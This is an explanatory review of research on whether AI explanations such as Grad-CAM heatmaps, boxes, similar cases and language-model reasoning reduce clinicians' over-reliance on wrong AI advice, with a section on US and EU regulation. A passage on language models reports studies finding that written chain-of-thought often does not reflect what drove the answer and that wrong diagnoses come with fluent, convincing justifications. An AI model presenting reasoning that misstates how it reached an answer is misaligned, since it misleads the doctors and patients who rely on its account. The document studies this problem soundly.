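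However, the people who most need advice are often the least able to judge it. Some answers are also impossible for anyone to verify in time. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient will develop a blood infection tomorrow depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation can show which facts a forecast was based on, but the forecast can be wrong even if all those facts are correct.

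Detecting the error and correcting it also take different knowledge. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so clear that both can always tell when it is wrong. They accept its right answers and otherwise rely on themselves:

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

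Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Neither of them ever follows wrong advice, but Blake is still wrong in 45% of cases. Similarly, a trainee who correctly rejects the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia may still miss the clot. Catching the AI's error protects the patient only if the trainee can make the right diagnosis or asks someone who can.

### The effort of checking

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Across five studies, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it gave an explanation, it showed the route to that exit.

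The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. When people saw only the suggested exit, they over-relied more on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size. On the largest mazes, where solving the maze unaided was slow but following a coloured line was still fairly easy, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

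Vasconcelos and colleagues then wrote the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which gave the same information as the highlighted route but took more work to use. People over-relied more with the list than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation. The researchers also tested a version in which the line turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they over-relied less when the reward was higher. So people read explanations when it is easy enough to do so or when the reward is high enough.

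However, the experiment guaranteed one of the argument's other premises, that checking an explanation will expose a mistake. Whenever the AI suggested the wrong exit, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this deliberately, to keep misleading explanations from confusing the results. A doctor who follows the reasoning for a wrong diagnosis may find no clearly false step. The experiment therefore shows that easier checking reduces over-reliance when checking is sure to work, but not how often it would work in a hospital.

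Fok and Weld describe a harder maze that is closer to diagnosis. The user must decide which of three exits has the shortest route, and the AI draws a route to one of them. The user can confirm that this route is open, but can't tell whether it is the shortest without the routes to the other two exits. Fok and Weld expect that showing one route would help little and that showing all three would be useful, though they didn't test this. Similarly, an argument for pneumonia may be sound without showing whether a clot would fit the symptoms better.

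Comparing the effort of checking an answer with the effort of solving the case alone also leaves out the easiest option, which is to accept the answer unchecked. Suppose a security assistant is wrong about one alert in 1,000, and a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of the errors. An analyst who checked 1,000 alerts would spend 50 hours and catch 0.8 errors on average, or about 62 hours per error caught. A better explanation that cut each check to one minute would reduce the time per error caught to about 21 hours. That may be well worth it if the error is a missed intrusion, but an analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has little reason to check.

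Fok and Weld tested their idea against published work by listing 29 experimental tasks and judging whether the explanation in each let users verify the answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Among the other 24, the pair clearly failed to do so in 21. In the remaining three the pair succeeded, but confidence scores without explanations had worked too. Fok and Weld made these judgements after the studies' results were published, which makes it easier to find a pattern. The five tasks where they judged that users could verify the answer were mazes and various kinds of question answering. The list's medical task, sepsis treatment, and its fraud-detection task were both among the failures.

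### How an explanation can discourage checking

Some explanations may make users less inclined to check a system's advice. Vered and colleagues based their explanations on principles from cognitive psychology, but the explanations did not reduce automation bias. They did shorten the time people took and often made them more accurate. If people had finished sooner because the explanations made checking easier, they should also have caught more of the system's errors. The results fit better with people checking less and gaining accuracy from advice that was usually good.

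Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for the psychological cause. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answer after seeing an AI's prediction, and 102 of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to it. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of the predictions were wrong. On average, each participant abandoned about one right answer because of wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones, so consulting the AI made participants less accurate overall.

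After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who saw explanations rated it as more transparent. In Matschak and colleagues' statistical model, greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer wrong switches (a coefficient of −0.26). But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and with holding the AI more responsible, both of which were associated with more wrong switches (together +0.43). The net association between transparency and wrong switches was +0.17, in the direction of over-reliance.

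This supports Skitka's suggestion, made about cockpits, that people make less effort when they feel the computer shares the responsibility. However, the experiment randomised only the explanations. People gave their ratings after deciding, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choices. The protective effect also appears only after the model adjusts for trust and responsibility. The correlation between explanations and wrong switches was just 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how explanations could backfire, but it doesn't establish that the explanations in this experiment did.

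### Where the law relies on the argument

American law gives software developers a reason to provide explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. One is that its developer intends it to let health professionals ["independently review the basis"](#) for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations.

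According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that fails any of the criteria as a device. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so a program that labels X-rays is a device however well its output is explained. The review criterion matters for tools that use records and text, such as one that recommends a drug.

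The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on January 29 to replace a January 6 version. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by disclosing the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Because these disclosures describe the software as a whole, they can help a doctor see that a tool is unsuitable for a child, for example, but not that its recommendation for a particular adult is wrong.

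According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. But the legal criterion concerns what the developer intends and what the professional is able to do, so software can meet it even if most doctors accept its wrong recommendations without reviewing anything.

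Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly and override it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. SAIG's guide to the Article, *Menselijk toezicht artikel 14*, advises organisations to write instructions on when to follow or disregard the AI's output, and to train staff to recognise the bias.

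These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The later date should cover much diagnostic software, which the EU regulates as a medical device.

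Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, questions whether human oversight guarantees meaningful review. A clinician who has already deferred to the AI may simply pass on its conclusion when a patient asks for an explanation. Article 14 at least recognises this risk, whereas under the American criterion, access to the reasons is the safeguard. Matschak and colleagues warn that rules requiring more explainability may not be enough if transparency itself increases over-reliance.

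### Thirteen medical studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. They screened 5,850 articles and included 45, of which 13 measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

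Most of the 13 results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they are weaker evidence for explanations than they may appear. Two of the five studies that found an improvement also found that explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong. They count as successes because the gains on right advice were larger, and with a less accurate AI the same explanations might have counted as failures. A result of "no difference" can also hide harm from wrong advice, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It can also mean that a study was too small to detect an effect.

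The count gives every study the same weight, regardless of its size or how serious the errors were. It also groups very different displays together, since Jackson and colleagues included anything described in a study as explaining or clarifying the AI's output. Only two of the 45 studies in the review specifically measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

The wider evidence also has gaps. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, 12 used simulated AI systems, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Only three involved large language models, partly because the search ended in May 2025. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the written arguments that doctors now get from AI systems, which are easier to read than a heatmap and can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

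## Heatmaps, boxes and similar cases in medical imaging

Researchers have tested heatmaps with clinicians more often than any other type of explanation for medical images. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI image readings. In 37 of them, the explanation showed how much parts of the image or other inputs influenced the output, usually as a heatmap. The most common method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), appeared in 20 studies.

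### How a Grad-CAM heatmap is made

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, which classify images using many filters that each detect one pattern. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to complex patterns such as a cloudy area with a blurred border. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each region. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical network ends with several hundred grids of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The rest of the network turns these grids into a score for each possible diagnosis.

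To make a heatmap for "pneumonia", the software takes five steps:

1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get a weight for that filter. The weight is positive if more of the filter's pattern would raise the pneumonia score, and negative if it would lower the score.
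3. In each cell of the grid, it multiplies every filter's number by that filter's weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of pneumonia.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, converts the numbers to colours and lays them over the image.

If *y* is the pneumonia score, *Aₖ(i, j)* is the number that filter *k* produces in cell *(i, j)*, and *Z* is the number of cells, then the filter's weight and the heat in each cell are:

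*wₖ* = (1/*Z*) × the sum over all cells of ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ(i, j)*

heat*(i, j)* = max(0, the sum over all filters of *wₖ* × *Aₖ(i, j)*)

Suppose a network had only three filters, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. In a cell at the base of the right lung, the filters output 4, 1 and 0, so the heat is 2.0 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.2 and the cell turns red. In a cell beside the heart, they output 1, 0 and 3. The sum is 0.5 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.7, and because negative sums are set to zero, the cell stays uncoloured.

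Because of the addition in step 3, a heatmap shows which areas of the image influenced the model's output but not what the model detected there. Nearly all of the 2.2 came from one filter, but the heatmap doesn't record which one, and usually nobody knows exactly what each filter responds to. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again, not as reassurance.

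The map is also coarse. A speck of calcium, which can be the only visible sign of an early breast cancer, may occupy a small part of one grid cell. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value appears red, even when the evidence behind that value is weak. A red patch therefore doesn't mean that the model was confident.

### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

Wrong AI advice can often mislead radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced readers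 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so the harm alone is smaller than the gaps.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a model with a systematic flaw. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read up to nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The vignettes included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. Six came with an AI prediction, and 226 participants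 also saw a heatmap with it.

Half of those predictions came from a standard model and half from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians had a visible reason to doubt the advice.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Biased advice lowered their accuracy to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

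In this experiment the explanation looked wrong when the answer was wrong, which is one of the conditions for explanations to protect users, so something else must have failed. The participants were not radiologists, and some may not have known that the highlighted area was irrelevant. Others may have assumed that heatmaps are always a little inaccurate, or looked only at the prediction. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they show that an odd-looking heatmap was not enough of a warning for this group.

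### Boxes compared with similar cases

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions compared two other kinds of explanation in an online experiment. The participants were 220 American physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were still in residency. Each physician examined eight chest X-rays in a medical image viewer and then saw advice that the researchers described as coming from an AI tool about as accurate as experts. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two for each physician.

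One group saw boxes around the regions of the X-ray that supposedly led to the AI's advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar. Physicians could accept the advice, edit it, or reject it and write their own diagnosis.

| | Boxes | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
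| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians did slightly worse with boxes, but there were only 429 such decisions and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, and interpreted faster alignment as reliance without verification. Physicians aligned faster with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Like the shorter decision times in Vered and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that people checked less.

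If we take the percentages in the table at face value, boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI is right and lower it by 2.5 when it is wrong. They therefore improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time (the break-even point is 7.5*a* = 2.5 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right). Any tool a hospital would consider should meet that threshold. A hospital that cared only about overall accuracy would choose boxes, even though they may make wrong advice slightly harder to resist.

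When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong, but this figure doesn't measure over-reliance because the physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice and some cases were hard. Even when the advice correctly named a rib fracture, only 64% of physicians who saw boxes and 46% of those who saw a similar case got the diagnosis right. The experiment also had no group with prediction-only advice, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. Physicians rated the advice about equally useful with both displays, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the differences in their behavior.

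Din and colleagues are more favourable to examples, which they found had the most consistently positive results of any kind of explanation, across 11 studies. The most rigorous of these studies, with 118 participants, compared heatmaps with counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't experts, and none of those measures shows whether people reject wrong advice.

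Two smaller studies are more relevant to over-reliance. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the AI's performance. Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because clinicians have to compare alternatives. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, however, the similar case always supported the AI's answer. A doctor who sees a classic pneumonia X-ray beside the patient's can see that the two look alike, but an X-ray of heart failure might look just as similar. Including examples of another diagnosis may therefore matter more than the choice between boxes and examples.

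### Why heatmaps helped six radiologists

The best result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), in which radiologists followed manipulated advice 36.1% of the time without a heatmap and 17.8% of the time with one. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category on a scale similar to BI-RADS.

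The researchers measured automation bias by how often radiologists followed the altered recommendation when they saw it before deciding. This happened in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In another 180 cases, radiologists gave a rating before seeing the recommendation. They then gave up a correct rating for the altered one in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Both rates were therefore about half as high with heatmaps.

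However, the heatmaps always came in the last round. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had spent one round with an AI whose advice was wrong nearly a third of the time. After a month's gap, individual images are harder to remember, but radiologists can still remember that the tool makes mistakes. They may have followed wrong advice less often in the last round partly because they had become more cautious. A comparison group that did the last round without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement was due to experience.

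The way the researchers created the errors raises another problem. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but mentions none to the heatmaps. Suppose the model rated a mass as suspicious, and the researchers lowered the rating but left the heatmap alone. The heatmap would still be bright over the mass, and a radiologist could notice that it didn't fit the reassuring recommendation. Real errors rarely cause such a mismatch, because the same faulty calculation produces both the recommendation and the heatmap. The experiment might then show that heatmaps help radiologists spot altered recommendations rather than a model's own mistakes. A change of only one category would often be too small to cause an obvious mismatch, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

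The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Pesapane and colleagues' adjusted analysis, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following altered advice by 0.56. Starting from 36.1%, that would mean a fall to about 24%, a smaller drop than in the raw counts. Two radiologists can easily differ by one category on the same mammogram, so some apparent cases of automation bias may have been ratings the radiologist would have given anyway. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, a far higher proportion than in screening.

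A larger experiment found no such benefit. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes mammograms with heatmaps that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand. Din and colleagues report that, across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Each condition had a separate group of radiologists, so practice couldn't favour the heatmaps. But participants had to click a button to see them, so the experiment measured the effect of offering heatmaps, which may be smaller than the effect of showing them to everyone.

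Other studies in the review also found that explanations added little to the prediction itself. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision after seeing an explanation, they changed it to a wrong answer 31% of the time. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for covid-19. Although the model was accurate, the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

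Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found harm. The two that found a benefit were the small studies of similar cases and of evidence for and against a diagnosis, not studies of ordinary heatmaps. By contrast, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Din and colleagues' search ended in November 2025, so the review doesn't include Pesapane and colleagues' result, which remains an exception.

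### When the AI flags nothing

In July 2026, Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking experiment on cancers that an AI tool had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten professional mammogram readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. It failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the mammograms.

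On those 14 mammograms, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. The readers had already seen these images once, which should, if anything, have made the second reading easier.

When the tool had missed the cancer, eye-tracking cameras recorded readers' eyes pausing on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. But a 6% fall seems small compared with the large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

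The readers also raised fewer false alarms with the tool. On the 14 healthy mammograms that it wrongly marked, their median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. On one of these, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool, but only two did when it displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. *Automation bias in action* (2026), the team's conference abstract, reports that readers' pauses on wrongly marked healthy mammograms were also slightly shorter with the tool. Readers may therefore have been less willing to call anything cancer when the tool was on, which would explain both the missed tumours and the drop in false alarms.

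Explanations can do very little to reveal a cancer that the AI tool missed. If the tool flags no finding, it has nothing to draw a box around. Software can still calculate a Grad-CAM heatmap for "cancer", but the tumour will stay uncoloured if the network's filters didn't respond to it. A heatmap for "benign" may not help either. *Grad-CAM Enabled Breast Cancer Classification with a 3D Inception-ResNet V2* reports that heatmaps for benign lesions often highlighted dense breast tissue without focusing on a particular mass. Showing a similar normal mammogram wouldn't rule out cancer, because it would only show that healthy breasts can look like this one.

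An "all clear" is a claim about every part of the image. To check it, a radiologist has to search the whole mammogram, which is the same work as reading it without AI. An explanation therefore can't reduce the work of checking, although it might when the tool points to one suspicious mass. Even a perfect method of explaining positive findings would mostly prevent errors of commission and would not reduce errors of omission.

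Marks on one part of an image can also draw attention away from the rest. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes an experiment with 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. With AI support, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately overall, but this shift in attention becomes dangerous when the tool marks something harmless and the tumour is elsewhere.

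An unmarked mammogram could at least come with information about the tool's reliability, such as a warning that its reading of this patient is uncertain. Researchers presented a system of this kind at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value, the share of all-clear results that are correct, of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so clearing everyone without looking would be correct more than 99% of the time. The tested mammograms must therefore have included a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. The two figures also do not measure how often radiologists accept a wrong all-clear.

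### Differences between individual clinicians

An average can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Nine were sonographers, who specialise in taking these scans, and one was a doctor training in obstetrics. Each judged 65 images without AI, then 65 with a model's estimate, then 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used images and heatmaps to compare parts of the scan with parts of scans the model had learned from.

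The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but that difference could be due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most clinicians would have done better to follow it more. Nicolson and colleagues defined over-reliance as relying on the model when its estimate was worse than the clinician's own, and under-reliance as not relying on it when its estimate was better. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

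Clinicians' average agreement with the model rose only from 70% without explanations to 73% with them, but some individuals changed much more. One clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both rounds. With explanations, some clinicians' estimates became more accurate and others' became less accurate.

Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who benefited, although with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong relationship. The clinicians who improved were more likely to say afterwards that the explanations had helped them (a correlation of −0.74 between that rating and the change in their error). This is more encouraging than the Johns Hopkins experiment, where physicians' ratings didn't reflect how the explanations affected them,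 but a hospital would get these ratings only after people had used the tool.

The task was also unfamiliar, because clinicians normally estimate fetal age from measurements and these participants had to judge it by eye. This may have made them more willing to defer to the AI. Their responses might vary less on a task they perform every day. Until someone tests that, a hospital that wants to know how a display affects its staff would have to compare each person's decisions with and without it, on cases where the answer is known and the AI is sometimes wrong.

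## Written reasoning and citations from language models in diagnosis

A heatmap shows where a model responded to an X-ray, but not what it detected there. A large language model can describe the finding in words, for example that the base of the right lung is cloudy and that this, together with a fever, suggests pneumonia. Doctors want reasons like this. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians' scepticism about language models often came from not seeing the evidence behind a diagnosis. Doctors can also check the claims that written reasons make about the patient. But a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis just as fluently, and most of the sentences in its justification may be true.

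### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers adopted it because it improves answers to complex problems. The steps may not show how the model reached its answer, though readers naturally assume they do. Some systems produce a diagnosis first and then generate text to accompany it. Even when the steps come first, they may have little effect on the answer.

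Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed one clinical detail in medical exam questions and asked the models again. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a small Llama model again wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Accuracy changed little when the researchers deliberately damaged the written steps and had the models continue from them, or when they asked for an answer without any steps.

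Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. The written reasoning is still misleading, because a doctor reading it would assume that the model had considered the changed detail. Most of the 11 models were small, and one trained on the output of a larger reasoning model ignored the change 51% of the time, so the problem may be less severe in stronger systems.

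Doctors can rarely detect this from the text alone. A language model writes clearly whether or not its diagnosis is right. Clarity is a better sign of competence in a colleague, because someone who writes a clear, detailed argument has usually examined the patient and knows the disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. An experiment with chest X-rays came close by comparing written explanations with heatmaps for the same kind of advice.

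### Text, heatmaps and both together

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a short written explanation, or with both. Participants believed each display came from a different AI model, but the same model chose every finding. That model was right in 70% of cases.

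The system chose the finding first and then wrote a sentence or two to justify it. It had learned to write these justifications from real radiology reports, so even a wrong finding read as if a radiologist had written it.

Overall accuracy was about the same with all four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, participants with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heatmaps, because they were more likely to accept the finding anyway. Across all cases, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average with the other displays, so text seems to have made them agree more often without making them better at telling when the AI was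 right.

Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the finding was right. Wrong findings often came with explanations that didn't look wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its explanations, which the radiologists had rated highly, misled participants into agreeing. Participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with a wrong finding when it came with relatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

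Adding a heatmap to the text helped most when accurate explanations accompanied correct findings and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. In those cases, people who saw both were 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw text alone, and 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the two kinds of evidence. A heatmap gives the reader something to compare with the text. For example, the text might describe a problem in the left lung while the heatmap highlights the right.

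Participants may also have been warier when they saw a heatmap. They ranked heatmaps as the worst of the four displays, slightly below no explanation, and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. They liked text best and rated it the most useful for deciding whether the AI was right, although it led to the most over-reliance. A hospital that chose a display by asking its staff would therefore probably have picked text.

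People spent 36.0 seconds on each X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 42.8 with text. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, faster decisions suggested that physicians were checking less. In this study, people took longer with text and still accepted more wrong advice, so at least some of the extra time must have gone on reading the explanation rather than examining the X-ray.

### Step-by-step reasoning for 101 radiologists

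The strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

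The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The first was a short answer, sometimes with a brief reason. The second was a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists.

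| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table separate cases where the explanation was correct from cases where it contained errors. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

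The bottom row supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer, so there is no sign that the longer reasoning helped them reject errors. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often with the reasoning, which may have raised their accuracy.

The step-by-step prompt also produced better diagnoses. In one case, a woman had a tumour in an eye that had been blind for years, and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The step-by-step prompt correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye, while the list put metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, first and left out melanoma. A radiologist who agreed with the step-by-step advice would have been right even without reading the reasoning.

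GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the step-by-step prompt and 15 with the short answer. Radiologists followed at least 90% of the right step-by-step diagnoses, so by a rough calculation, one more right diagnosis in 20 could account for up to 4.5 points (90% of 5) of their 7.2-point advantage over the short-answer group. The list's first diagnosis was right in only 13 cases. By the same calculation, those three fewer right diagnoses could account for up to 13.5 points, more than the 9.7-point gap between the step-by-step and list groups.

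Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by looking only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, compared with 77.6% without AI. The researchers point out that this check leaves out cases where the advice made a larger difference. The check is also small, since the percentages and group sizes fit a set of eight cases. With scores this high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so the check can't show whether reasoning helps when the AI is wrong.

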